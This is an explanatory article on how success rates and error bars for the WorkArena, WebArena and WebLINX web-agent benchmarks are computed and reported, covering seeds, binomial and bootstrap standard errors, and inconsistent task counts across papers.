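# Reporting web-agent benchmark results: seeds, standard errors and misleading success rates on WorkArena, WebArena and WebLINX

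## What the three benchmarks measure and what a seed changes

Web agents are programs that carry out instructions by operating a web browser. A large language model reads a description of the current page, chooses an action such as clicking a button or typing into a field, then reads the page again. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. They usually publish one percentage per agent, sometimes with a margin of error. WebArena (2023), WorkArena (2024) and WebLINX (2024) are three popular benchmarks.

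How much a reader can trust such a percentage depends on how many tasks it covers, how many attempts the agent made at each, and what changed between attempts. Papers often describe that change with the word "seed", which has several meanings. A second seed gives the agent a new problem on WorkArena but can only repeat the same problem on WebArena.

### One episode

An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to scoring. BrowserGym is a software library that runs all three benchmarks through a common interface, and *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence. A setup function first opens the starting page, creates any records the task needs and returns the goal. The agent then receives an observation, which contains the goal, the open tabs, the content of the current page and any error message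 from its last action. The page may be given as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text outline of the page's elements. The agent replies with an action, such as clicking the element labelled a51, and the browser executes it. After every action, a validation function checks the result and returns a reward and a flag indicating whether the episode should stop. The episode also stops when the agent reaches its step limit, for which BrowserGym's suggested values are 30 for WebArena and the basic WorkArena tasks, and 50 for the longer WorkArena tasks.

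Two episodes from that paper show how a single step can change the result. The task was to order six standard laptops with a given software configuration. An agent running GPT-4o tried to set the quantity by clicking the "6" in a drop-down menu. The click failed, but the agent assumed in its next written reasoning that the quantity was set, and it ordered one laptop. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar problem on the same task when a checkbox did not respond to a click, but it clicked the checkbox's label instead and finished the order. The GPT-4o episode counts as a failure, just as it would if the agent had never found the shop.

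An agent's success rate is the share of its episodes that count as successes. On WorkArena and WebArena, each episode scores either 1 or 0.

### WorkArena and its longer levels

Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *WorkArena*, built their benchmark on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for IT requests, purchases and other office administration. WorkArena consists of 33 templates. A template is a task pattern with blanks, such as "order this many of that item in this configuration", and filling in the blanks gives a task instance. (The paper calls the templates "tasks", so "33 tasks" in a results table means 33 templates.) There are 19,912 instances in all:

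| Category | Templates | Instances | What the validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists (filter or sort) | 12 | 6,900 | The list on the page meets the requested conditions |
| Forms | 5 | 5,000 | The database holds a new record with the right values |
| Service catalogue | 9 | 3,550 | The database holds the right order |
| Dashboards | 4 | 1,862 | The agent's answer contains the right numbers and labels |
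| Menus | 2 | 1,600 | The right page is open, or the right user is logged in |
| Knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | The agent's answer is on a list of accepted answers |

The total partly reflects a cap on the number of instances per template. Filtering a list or filling in a form allows an enormous number of combinations, so Drouin and colleagues kept 1,000 random ones per template. At the other extreme, the template for ordering an Apple Watch has only 10 instances. If each seed picks one of those at random, ten seeds will reach six or seven different instances on average, and the rest will be repeats.

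A new seed can also make a task easier or harder, by a lot on some templates and hardly at all on others. The filtering tasks ask for one to five conditions, and the sorting tasks for up to three columns. Each template comes with an oracle, a hand-written program that solves it, and the number of browser actions the oracle needs is a rough measure of the task's length. Drouin and colleagues counted an average of 17.3 actions over ten sampled instances of the template for filtering a list of company assets, with a standard deviation of 6.5. For ordering an iPad mini, they counted 6.0 with no variation.

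The same counts show that the score depends partly on the step limit. The oracle takes 47 actions on average to complete the form for a new hardware asset. An agent limited to 30 steps, with one action per step, will probably fail many instances of this task however well it understands them.

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) added two harder levels, and the original templates became level 1. Levels 2 and 3 share the same 341 workflows, which makes 682 tasks, and the validator still returns 0 or 1 for each. The two levels differ in how the agent learns what to do. In one level 2 task, the agent receives chat instructions to open the expense module, filter for entries whose description contains a certain code, and delete the duplicates. At level 3, the chat message for the same workflow contains only a request to complete the task. The agent has to read a ticket on the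 starting page, follow its reference to an article in the company's knowledge base, and apply the rules in that article. Some workflows are deliberately impossible, and the agent succeeds by declaring them so and, in some cases, giving the reason.

On these levels, one seed generates a whole list of instances, which Boisvert and colleagues call a curriculum. They reserve seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation, and their own evaluation used 235 instances per level. The sampling procedure spreads instances across five skills, so the mix differs from that of the full benchmark. Data-driven decision making accounts for 156 of the 341 workflows (46%) but only 55 of the 235 instances (23%), while information retrieval accounts for 39 workflows (11%) and 56 instances (24%). Some retrieval workflows must therefore appear more than once, and at least 101 decision-making workflows do not appear. A level 2 score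 is an average over the curriculum's mix, and a different seed can change which workflows the curriculum includes as well as how their blanks are filled.

### WebArena

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, used a fixed list of tasks instead. They built working versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects and an administration system for an online store, along with a map and an offline Wikipedia. Research groups host the sites themselves in Docker containers, which are packaged copies they can delete and start again from the original state.

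WebArena's task writers produced 241 templates and chose the values for the blanks by hand, about 3.3 sets per template, which gave 812 instances. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, where the two site names are the blanks. The benchmark has no mechanism for drawing new instances.

Published counts of WebArena's tasks are inconsistent. BrowserGym's overview table lists all 812 instances under "task templates", and Drouin and colleagues give 190 tasks in one place and 812 in another. A margin of error depends on both the 812 instances and the 241 templates, because instances of one template tend to resemble each other. They still differ in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "Fork metaseq", which means copying one software repository, and "Fork all repos from Facebook", which comes from the same template but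 requires doing so repeatedly.

WebArena scores the outcome of an episode, whatever route the agent took. For questions, the evaluator (the program or model that decides whether an episode succeeded) compares the agent's answer with a reference. Depending on the task, it requires an identical answer, looks for key phrases, or uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. That model is GPT-4 in the original WebArena paper and GPT-3.5 in BrowserGym's description. For tasks that change something, a program checks the result. If the task is to post a question in the New York forum, for example, the program finds the newest post and checks its address and text. A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop's site does not give, and the agent should say so.

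Drouin and colleagues call WebArena deterministic. Its websites are, since the same action in the same state leads to the same next page, but the agents are not. Zhou and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, so the models sampled from the likely next words instead of always taking the most likely one. A different word early in an episode can lead to a different click, after which two episodes of the same task may have little in common.

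### WebLINX

WebLINX tests models on recordings instead of running websites. Lù, Kasner and Reddy (2024), in *WEBLINX*, recorded pairs of people as an instructor typed requests into a chat and a navigator carried them out in a browser on real sites. The 2,337 recordings cover 155 sites and average 43 turns, each a single utterance or browser action. At test time, the model sees the saved page and the recent history and predicts the navigator's next action, which the evaluator compares with what the person did. The next turn continues from the person's action, whatever the model predicted. BrowserGym therefore treats every recorded action as a separate one-step task. It lists 31,586 of these tasks, and the test split that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran contains 2,650.

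The score for a turn has two ingredients. Intent match (IM) is 1 if the model chose the right type of action and 0 otherwise. Similarity then scales it. For actions on a page element, the measure is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the predicted and the recorded element share on the screen, divided by the area that they cover together. For text, it is an F1 score for overlapping strings of characters, and for web addresses an F1 score for overlapping segments. The turn score $s$ is

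$$s = \begin{cases} \text{IM} \times \text{IoU} & \text{for a click or a form submission} \\ \text{IM} \times \text{F1} & \text{for saying something or loading an address} \\ \text{IM} \times \text{IoU} \times \text{F1} & \text{for typing into a field} \end{cases}$$

and the overall score is the plain average of $s$ over all turns. Suppose the person clicked a button and the model clicks a box that contains the button and is twice as large. The intent matches, the IoU is one half, and the turn earns 0.5.

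This average is not a success rate. A score of 25% could mean that the model predicted a quarter of the turns perfectly and scored zero on the rest, or that it scored 25% on every turn. Neither implies that an agent would finish a quarter of the tasks. Lù and colleagues rejected the success rate for their benchmark because the instructor's objective is incomplete in the first turn and develops during the conversation.

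The turn score can also understate or overstate how useful an action is. In one sample, the user asks for a search for "biotechnology" on an encyclopedia site. The recorded person clicked on the search box, while GPT-4 Turbo predicted typing "biotechnology" into it. The turn scores 0 because the action types differ, though the prediction would probably have advanced the task faster on a live site.

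Conversely, a high turn score is weak evidence of success over a whole conversation. The test split with familiar websites has 1,846 scored turns in 100 recordings, or about 18 each. A model with an independent 0.9 probability of getting each turn right would get all 18 right only about 15% of the time ($0.9^{18} \approx 0.15$). That 15% would not be a success rate, since there may be other good routes to the same goal. Lù and colleagues acknowledge that static recordings cannot be used to assess those routes.

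### Three meanings of "seed"

A task seed is a number that determines which instance of a template the agent receives. The laptop order above used seed 99. Another seed would give the agent a different order to place from the same template.

A repeated run is another attempt by the same agent at the same instance. Authors sometimes call this a seed too, since a seed number may control how the language model samples its words. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues write that a temperature of 0 removes most of this randomness, and they find it less worrying than other sources of variation because it is independent from one run to the next. Independent noise averages out over enough episodes, but a single pass over a few hundred tasks still contains some of it. The other sources they describe are harder to deal with. For example, a provider may silently update a model behind the same name,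 and a run made months later then arguably tests a different agent.

A training seed fixes the random choices made during an agent's training, such as the order of the examples. Benchmarks don't supply it, and an agent that only prompts an existing model doesn't have one. Lù and colleagues did train models, but only once each, with a fixed seed, because of the computing required. Their results describe those particular models, and training again with another seed might have produced better or worse ones. One run per model gives no way to estimate by how much.

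| Benchmark | What a new task seed changes | What a repeated run repeats | Score per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena, level 1 | The instance of each of the 33 templates | The same instances | 0 or 1 |
| WorkArena++, levels 2 and 3 | The list of instances, 235 per level in the published evaluation | The same list | 0 or 1 |
| WebArena | There is no task seed | The same 812 instances, after a reset of the sites | 0 or 1 |
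| WebLINX | There is no task seed | The same recorded turns | Anything from 0 to 1 |

BrowserGym's overview table lists seed diversity as "high" for WorkArena and "none" for WebArena and WebLINX. A second seed reported on WebArena or WebLINX can therefore only mean a repeated run, unless the researchers also retrained the agent.

WorkArena agents usually get one attempt per task seed, which mixes variation between instances with variation between runs on the same instance. If an agent solves five of ten instances of a template, it may always solve those five and never the others, or it may have an even chance on every instance. Only repeated runs on the same seeds would distinguish the two cases, and the difference matters to someone who wants to rely on the agent for one particular job.

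### Standard error and confidence interval

Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 episodes. Larger tables do include scores from this few episodes. For example, WorkArena's knowledge base category has a single template, so ten task seeds give it ten episodes. The agent's measured success rate is $\hat p = 0.4$. Its true rate, the average over an unlimited number of such episodes, is unknown.

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one that chance in the sampling would cause. For $n$ independent episodes that each score 0 or 1, the estimate is the binomial standard error:

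$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{10}} \approx 0.155$$

If many groups each ran ten fresh episodes with this agent, their success rates would typically differ from its true rate by about 15 percentage points. This standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 330 episodes (33 templates with ten seeds each) it would be 2.7 points at the same success rate. For partial scores like those of WebLINX, the standard error is instead the standard deviation of the turn scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Both formulas assume that the results are independent, which is doubtful for instances of the same template or turns of the same recording.

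Very different true success rates could easily produce 4 successes in 10 episodes. An agent with a true rate of 20% would get 4 or more successes about 12% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 60% would get 4 or fewer about 17% of the time. These ten episodes therefore aren't enough to distinguish the two agents.

A confidence interval applies this reasoning to every possible true rate. One standard method keeps each rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of 4 or more successes and at least a 2.5% chance of 4 or fewer. For 4 successes out of 10, the remaining rates run from 12% to 74%. This range is called a 95% confidence interval because, if researchers repeated the study many times and computed a new interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies between 12% and 74% in this one case.

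The meaning of "the true rate" depends on which kind of seed produced the ten episodes. With ten task seeds on the knowledge base template, it is the agent's success rate over the template's 1,000 questions. With ten repeated runs on one WebArena instance, it is the agent's success rate on that instance, and the interval from 12% to 74% does not apply to the other 811 instances.

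## What published results have reported

Zhou and colleagues reported the first WebArena scores in 2023 without a margin of error. The WorkArena papers of 2024 reported standard errors, and a revised version of WebArena added 95% confidence intervals in 2025. The methods for calculating these margins differ, and the same WebArena score of 23.5% appears with a standard error of 0.7 points in one paper and 1.5 points in another.

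The agents in papers from 2023 and 2024 are long out of date, so their scores are useful only as a record of how researchers reported results.

| Paper | Benchmark | Results behind each agent's score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | WebArena | 812 tasks | None |
| Lù and colleagues, 2024 | WebLINX | 1,846 turns on familiar websites; 4,184 to 7,725 turns in each of four harder splits | None |
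| Drouin and colleagues, 2024 | WorkArena, WebArena | 330 episodes (33 templates, 10 seeds each); 812 episodes (one per task) | Standard error from a stratified bootstrap |
| Boisvert and colleagues, 2024 | WorkArena++ | 235 episodes per level | Standard error |
| Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, 2024 | All of these | 330 episodes at WorkArena level 1, 235 at each higher level, 812 on WebArena; 2,650 turns on WebLINX | Standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ |

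### Percentages without error bars

The best agent in the WebArena paper used GPT-4 and wrote out its reasoning before each action. It completed 117 of 812 tasks, a success rate of 14.41%. The rate is reported to a hundredth of a percentage point, although one task changes it by 0.12 points. Its binomial standard error is 1.2 points, or about ten tasks.

The decimals also show how many tasks each percentage is based on. Zhou and colleagues gave separate scores for possible and impossible tasks. The agents' scores on the impossible ones are all multiples of 1/36, which implies 36 such tasks and 776 possible ones. GPT-4 recognised 16 of the impossible tasks (44.44%). When prompted to stop at any task it believed impossible, it recognised 28, but it completed only 67 of the possible tasks instead of 101. The 12 additional impossible tasks raised its score on that group by 33 percentage points,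 while the loss of 34 possible tasks lowered its score on the larger group by only 4 points. Its overall score fell to 11.70%.

The human success rate of 78.24% in the same column of that table comes from a different set of tasks. Five computer science students attempted 170 tasks, one from each of 170 templates, and completed 133. The standard error is 3.2 points, which is small compared with the 64-point gap between people and GPT-4. Sampling error matters more for the students' score of 100.00% on impossible tasks. The other human percentages are consistent only with a sample containing seven such tasks. By the method described earlier for 4 successes out of 10, a result of 7 out of 7 is compatible with any true rate above 59%.

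One of the WebArena scores doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks. A GPT-3.5 agent has a reported score of 5.10%, but 41 successes out of 812 would be 5.05% and 42 would be 5.17%. A few missing episodes or a typing error could explain this.

The appendix contains something close to a repeated run. Another GPT-3.5 agent scored 6.16% (50 successes) at a temperature of 1.0, the setting used for the main results, and 6.28% (51 successes) at a temperature of 0. Zhou and colleagues added the temperature 0 result to help others replicate their work. The similar totals are weak evidence that scores are stable from run to run, because the temperature also changed and two runs can reach the same total by solving different tasks.

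Lù and colleagues reported WebLINX scores to one decimal place in their main results and two in the appendix, also without error bars. The standard deviations in the appendix are for the lengths of the recordings. The test data has one split with familiar websites and four harder ones: new websites, new kinds of website, new geographic regions, and recordings whose instructor could not see the screen.

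Some WebLINX rankings change with the split. Sheared-LLaMA, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 37.4 on familiar websites, while the much larger LLaMA-2 13B scored 37.0. Across the harder splits, LLaMA-2 led by 25.2 to 25.0. Lù and colleagues reasonably describe the two as performing equally well, but their tables don't show how large a gap must be to be meaningful.

The appendix also breaks the scores down by type of action, and some of the groups are very small. In the split with familiar websites, the percentages for loading a web address are consistent with 30 turns. LLaMA-2 13B scored 77.43 on these turns and the 7B version scored 73.43. One turn can change the score by up to 3.3 points, so the 4-point difference could come from two turns.

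The averages over the harder splits in these breakdowns count each split equally, whatever its size. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 15.61, 25.32, 16.15 and 38.15 for loading an address, and the printed average is 23.81. The 38.15 came from about 79 turns, while the largest group had about 140. If every turn counted equally, the average would be about 22.0. A standard error for the printed average would also have to weight the splits equally.

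Lù and colleagues compared a prompt that only listed the available actions with one that also described each action and gave an example. With the longer prompt, GPT-4V's score fell from 13.52 to 13.04 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 10.87 to 8.50. They concluded that there were no substantial differences, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had lost more than a fifth of its score. They didn't report standard errors, so a reader can't tell whether chance alone could explain a drop of 2.4 points on this split.

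The table for that test also gives scores for the shorter prompt that are about 0.6 points higher than the main table's scores for the same models on the same split. GPT-4V, for instance, has 13.52 in that table and 12.9 in the main one. Random variation would be unlikely to move three models by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so the two tables probably differ in how the scores were calculated or in which turns they include.

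The paper does measure how much people's choices vary. Three annotators chose the next action for 134 turns, and Lù and colleagues scored each choice against the closest alternative from the other annotators and the original recording. The annotators scored between 44.84 and 47.56, the original navigator scored 48.07, and LLaMA-2 13B scored 31.45. These figures allow a comparison between the model and people, but they don't measure how much the model's score would change with other recordings or another training seed.

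### Standard errors from different methods

Drouin and colleagues ran ten task seeds per template on WorkArena and made one attempt per task on WebArena, to fit a range of experiments into a fixed budget. They estimated standard errors with a stratified bootstrap. On WorkArena, this usually means the following steps:

1. For each template, draw ten results at random from its ten actual results. The same result may come up more than once.
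2. Average the 330 drawn results.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the standard deviation of the 1,000 averages as the standard error.

The method is "stratified" because each draw stays within one template, so every template keeps its share of the total. Drouin and colleagues reported the average of the 1,000 averages as the success rate. This figure should be almost identical to the ordinary success rate.

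They wrote that they "usually observe a sufficiently low standard error" to support their conclusions. That is reasonable for the main comparison on WorkArena, where GPT-4o scored 42.7 ± 1.5, Llama 3 scored 17.9 ± 1.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 6.1 ± 1.3. It is less reasonable for some categories in the same table. On the knowledge base template, which had ten episodes, GPT-4o succeeded in eight (80.0 ± 12.2) and the version that also received screenshots succeeded in seven (70.0 ± 13.9).

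The paper also reports a second set of scores for the same three agents, from experiments that switched agent features on and off. The unmodified agents scored 45.5%, 20.0% and 8.5% in these experiments, 2 to 3 points higher than in the main results. According to a footnote, the differences are due to the seed.

The number of episodes probably changed too. Every GPT-4o and Llama 3 score on WorkArena in these experiments is a multiple of 1/165, which is consistent with five seeds per template rather than the ten in the stated protocol. GPT-4o's error bar is also larger, at 2.2 points compared with 1.5 in the main results, which is about the increase that halving the number of episodes would cause. GPT-3.5's scores require the full 330 episodes, and its error bar is 1.3 points in both sets of results.

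Boisvert and colleagues reprinted the earlier scores beside their own results for WorkArena++, but with different standard errors:

| Agent and benchmark | Success rate | Error in the WorkArena paper | Error in the WorkArena++ paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WorkArena | 42.7% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3, WorkArena | 17.9% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, WebArena | 23.5% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3, WebArena | 11.0% | 0.6 | 1.1 |

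The success rates are the same and, according to the caption, come from the WorkArena paper. The caption doesn't mention that the standard errors changed. The new standard errors match the binomial formula, though the same row of WebArena scores also has 12.6 ± 0.5 for the model Mixtral, where the formula gives 1.2. A reader checking whether another agent beats 23.5% would judge the uncertainty differently depending on which paper they read.

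The reprinted scores for MiniWoB, an older collection of 125 toy web tasks, don't match the originals. GPT-4o scores 66.1% in the WorkArena paper and 71.3% in the reprint. The number of seeds per task also differs, with ten in the WorkArena paper and five in the reprint.

On each new level of WorkArena++, each agent attempted a single list of 235 instances. In a footnote, Boisvert and colleagues suggest averaging over several of the ten evaluation seeds to reduce the standard error. Using all ten would give 2,350 episodes per level if every list had the same length. The researchers also ask developers to tune agents on other benchmarks or, failing that, on other seeds, so that the evaluation seeds stay unfamiliar to the agents.

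Every agent in that paper scored 0.0 ± 0.0 at level 3. The standard error is zero only because the formula gives zero whenever all episodes have the same result. An agent with a true success rate of 1% would still fail all 235 instances about 9% of the time.

The human comparison in WorkArena++ is better than the one in WebArena because GPT-4o attempted the same instances as the people, and both scores have error bars. Fifteen people worked on 98 instances. At level 2, they scored 93.9 ± 3.4 and GPT-4o scored 2.1 ± 2.0.

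In December 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues calculated standard errors the same way for every benchmark in BrowserGym, dividing the standard deviation of an agent's scores, $\sigma$, by the square root of the number of episodes, $N$. For WebLINX, they reported 13.7 ± 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet over 2,650 turns. They described their metric as the task success rate on all benchmarks, although WebLINX doesn't measure task success.

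The number after "±" in all these tables is one standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's WebArena score of 36.2 ± 1.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 32.9% to 39.5%.

The BrowserGym table also has error bars for evaluations that did not take place. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran only Claude 3.5 Sonnet at WorkArena level 3, where it scored 0.4 ± 0.4, or one success in 235. The table lists every other model at 0.0 ± 0.0. They describe these evaluations as skipped in the caption, and write in the text that they took the results from WorkArena++ because the agents were similar and they strongly expected the same scores. WorkArena++ has no results for o1 Mini, so the zero for that model is a plausible prediction.

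Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues write that GPT-4o improved at level 2 from 3.8% in WorkArena++ to 8.5% in their own tests, and they suggest that a newer version of the model or exposure to the benchmark during training might explain it. However, the agent that scored 3.8% saw screenshots, while theirs used only text. The closer comparison is with the text-only agent in WorkArena++, which scored 3.0%.

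BrowserGym's online leaderboard shows uncertainty differently. When other people reproduce a result, the leaderboard displays the range of their scores beside the original. This range can include the effects of software updates and unannounced model changes, which a standard error from a single study doesn't capture. It isn't a confidence interval, though, because it never narrows as people add results, whereas a standard error shrinks with more data.

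### Template averages and confidence intervals

*WebArena Verified* (El Hattami et al., 2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty scoring rules and replaced substring matching with stricter comparisons. For the one baseline agent evaluated, the new version reduced false negatives (successes that the evaluator marks as failures) by about 11%. Because of these changes, scores on the revised benchmark are not directly comparable with scores on the original.

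El Hattami and colleagues also changed how results are averaged and displayed. They report template-level macro averages, which average the results within each template and then across templates. If an agent solves all six instances of one template and fails two other templates that have one instance each, its average is 6/8 (75%) over instances but 1/3 (33%) over templates.

Both averages are valid. The template average gives every kind of job equal weight, while the instance average gives more weight to templates for which the task writers happened to supply more values. The two are identical on WorkArena level 1 because every template gets the same number of seeds.

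In the first WebArena paper, Zhou and colleagues plotted success rates for 61 templates on which their GPT agents had some success. GPT-4 solved every instance of only four of these templates, and GPT-3.5 did so for none. This is a reason to look at templates separately, because an overall percentage does not show whether an agent can do a few kinds of job reliably or many kinds occasionally.

El Hattami and colleagues added 95% confidence intervals and a breakdown of how agents fail. They also selected a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, which reduces the cost of an evaluation by 83%. Because these tasks are difficult, scores on the subset are not directly comparable with scores on all 812 tasks.

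### Which tasks recent papers count

Error bars help compare two agents only if both were scored on the same tasks, and recent papers on WebArena and its variants often use different tasks. Eight papers, including the one by El Hattami and colleagues, illustrate the range, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each choice is.

The most popular of these small versions is WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks from a benchmark suite called VisualAgentBench. *WebATLAS* (2025), which describes an agent with a memory of past experience, uses it and names two earlier agents, WebRL and Plan-and-Act, that did the same. The paper justifies this choice partly by saying that many of the original tasks are impossible, since people completed only 78% of them. The human result doesn't support this, because Zhou and colleagues found that half of the students' failures came from misread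 instructions (such as giving a distance when asked for a travel time), incomplete answers or unfinished work.

WebArena-Lite also has scoring problems. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a human review of all 165 tasks that found a consistent gap between measured performance and what the reviewers observed.

Papers that intend to use the full task list may still report results on fewer tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded. An agent that solved 400 of the 789 would score 50.7%. Over all 812 tasks, its score could be anywhere from 49.3% to 52.1%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve.

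*WebAnything* (2026) compares a model before and after training on matched sets of WebArena Verified tasks. It also gives a good example of how to report a lost task, using an unrelated benchmark called Odysseys. One of the 45 tasks failed for technical reasons after training, so the paper compares results on the other 44 and reports the original model's score on all 45 separately. It also reports that the model met 41 of 208 scoring conditions before training and 54 afterwards, so readers can recalculate the percentages without guessing the denominator.

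*Surfer 2* (2025) still uses the full list of 812 tasks. When an answer needs a language model to score it, five GPT-4.1 judges vote. The majority vote reduces random judging errors, but all five votes score the same attempt by the agent, so they don't show how a second attempt would go.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports overall and per-website success rates on WebArena Verified. *WebChoreArena* (2025) introduces more tedious tasks on WebArena's four main websites. It has about 4.5 instances per template, compared with WebArena's 3.3, so the same number of tasks covers fewer distinct templates.

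| Paper | Task set | What to check before comparing scores |
|---|---|---|
| *WebChoreArena*, June 2025 | New tasks on four WebArena sites | About 4.5 related instances per template |
| *WebATLAS*, October 2025 | WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | A selected subset of the original |
| *Surfer 2*, October 2025 | WebArena, 812 tasks | Majority vote of five model judges |
| *WebArena Verified*, 2025 | 812 revised tasks, or 137 hard ones | Average over templates; 95% intervals |
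| *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, April 2026 | WebArena Verified | Overall and per-website success rates |
| *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, October 2026 | WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | Human review beside the automatic score |
| *Web$hell*, October 2026 | WebArena Verified, 789 tasks | 23 tasks missing |
| *WebAnything*, October 2026 | WebArena Verified | Same tasks for both models |

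Scores on the smaller task sets also have more random error. At a success rate of 50%, with one attempt per task, the binomial standard error is 1.8 points for 812 tasks, 3.9 points for the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, and 4.3 points for the 137 hard tasks of WebArena Verified. A four-point lead on WebArena-Lite is therefore about as large as the standard error of a single agent's score.

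## Calculating the standard error of one agent's score

GPT-4o scored 42.7% on WorkArena in 2024. The standard error of that score is 1.5 points if only the seeds would change in a repeat of the evaluation, 2.7 points if every episode would vary independently, and at least 5.5 points if the templates themselves would change. The 2.7-point figure is the binomial standard error, the simplest of the three.

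### The binomial standard error

Suppose an agent succeeds in one episode with probability $p$. Its score is 1 or 0, with an average of $p$. The squared distance from that average is $(1-p)^2$ with probability $p$, and $p^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the variance of one score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent results add, so the number of successes in $n$ episodes has variance $np(1-p)$. The success rate is that number divided by $n$, so its variance is $np(1-p)/n^2 = p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root of this variance. Since the true $p$ is unknown, we use the measured rate instead.

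GPT-4o completed 191 of WebArena's 812 tasks in the same year, or 23.5%:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.235 \times 0.765}{812}} \approx 0.015$$

The standard error is 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20.6% to 26.4%. With one attempt at each of the 812 tasks, the standard error stays between 1.6 and 1.8 points for any success rate from 30% to 70%.

Standard errors of this size make the second decimal place in recent results pointless. Steel, whose leaderboard collects published WebArena scores, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt at 50.25% in full precision and 50.86% in a heavily compressed version. Compression usually lowers a model's accuracy, but here the compressed version leads by five tasks. That lead is smaller than the standard error of either score, which is 1.8 points, or about 14 tasks.

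The binomial formula slightly overstates the standard error for partial scores such as WebLINX's. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so partial scores cannot vary more than all-or-nothing scores with the same average. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models wrongly uses the formula for F1 scores. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 13.7 on 2,650 WebLINX turns, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.67 points. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used the standard deviation of the turn scores and got 0.6.

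### The unexplained 0.7 on WebArena

Drouin and colleagues reported a standard error of 0.7 points for the 23.5% score, less than half the binomial figure. Their stratified bootstrap redraws results within each task, but each WebArena task had only one result. Every redraw would return that same result, so all 1,000 averages would be 23.5% and the standard error would be zero. With only one attempt per task, the bootstrap can't estimate how much results would vary if the agent repeated a task.

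Something else must have gone into the calculation. Grouping the tasks by template would give a nonzero error on WebArena, but it would not explain the nonzero errors beside scores of 0% in the same table. GPT-3.5 failed all ten episodes of WorkArena's knowledge base template, and its entry is 0.0 ± 4.3, although resampling ten zeros can only give a standard error of 0.

The paper's description can't be complete either. It defines the printed success rate as the average of the 1,000 bootstrap averages, none of which can be negative. If the success rate is zero, all of those averages must be zero, so their standard deviation must be zero too.

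One possibility is smoothing, which means adding an imaginary result to each task so that a run of identical results still shows some spread. Suppose the calculation added a single result of 0.5. Zero successes in ten then become eleven values, ten of 0 and one of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.144. The average of eleven draws has a standard error of $0.144/\sqrt{11}$, or 4.3 points, exactly as printed. On WebArena, every task would have two values, its real result and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error over 812 tasks would be $0.25/\sqrt{2 \times 812}$, or 0.6 points. The guess fits other entries in the table as well:

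| Result | Printed standard errors | Standard error with one added 0.5 per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10, knowledge base | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0 of 20, menus | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 0 of 60, filtering lists (four agents) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| WebArena, all 812 tasks (four agents) | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| WebArena, 76 navigation tasks (four agents) | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2.0 |

This remains a guess. The team ran its experiments with AgentLab, a toolkit for testing web agents, but the toolkit's documentation neither confirms nor rules it out. It lists two functions for calculating a standard error, both described as "Get the standard error for a binary metric", and lists no bootstrap function.

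If the guess is right, any agent with one attempt at each of WebArena's 812 tasks would get a standard error of 0.6 points, whatever its success rate. The printed errors are consistent with this. They are 0.6 or 0.7 points for agents that scored from 6.7% to 24.0%, while the binomial formula gives 0.9 to 1.5 points for the same agents. A reader who wants an error bar for these WebArena scores should recalculate it from the success rate and the 812 tasks.

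### Three error bars for one WorkArena score

On WorkArena, the bootstrap has ten results per template to redraw, so it does measure something. GPT-4o succeeded in 141 of its 330 episodes.

| What would change in a repeat | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same 33 templates | 1.5 points | 40% to 46% |
| 330 independent episodes | 2.7 points | 37% to 48% |
| New templates | At least 5.5 points | 32% to 54%, or wider |

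The standard error of 1.5 points applies when another team tests the same agent on ten new instances of each of the same 33 templates. It is the right error for checking a replication or detecting that a provider has changed a model. It is small because much of GPT-4o's score was predictable from the template. The agent failed all 60 episodes of the six list-filtering templates, and it would probably fail all or nearly all 60 with new seeds. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves 14 of the templates and never solves the other 19 would score 42.4% with any seeds, so its error from the choice of seeds would be zero.

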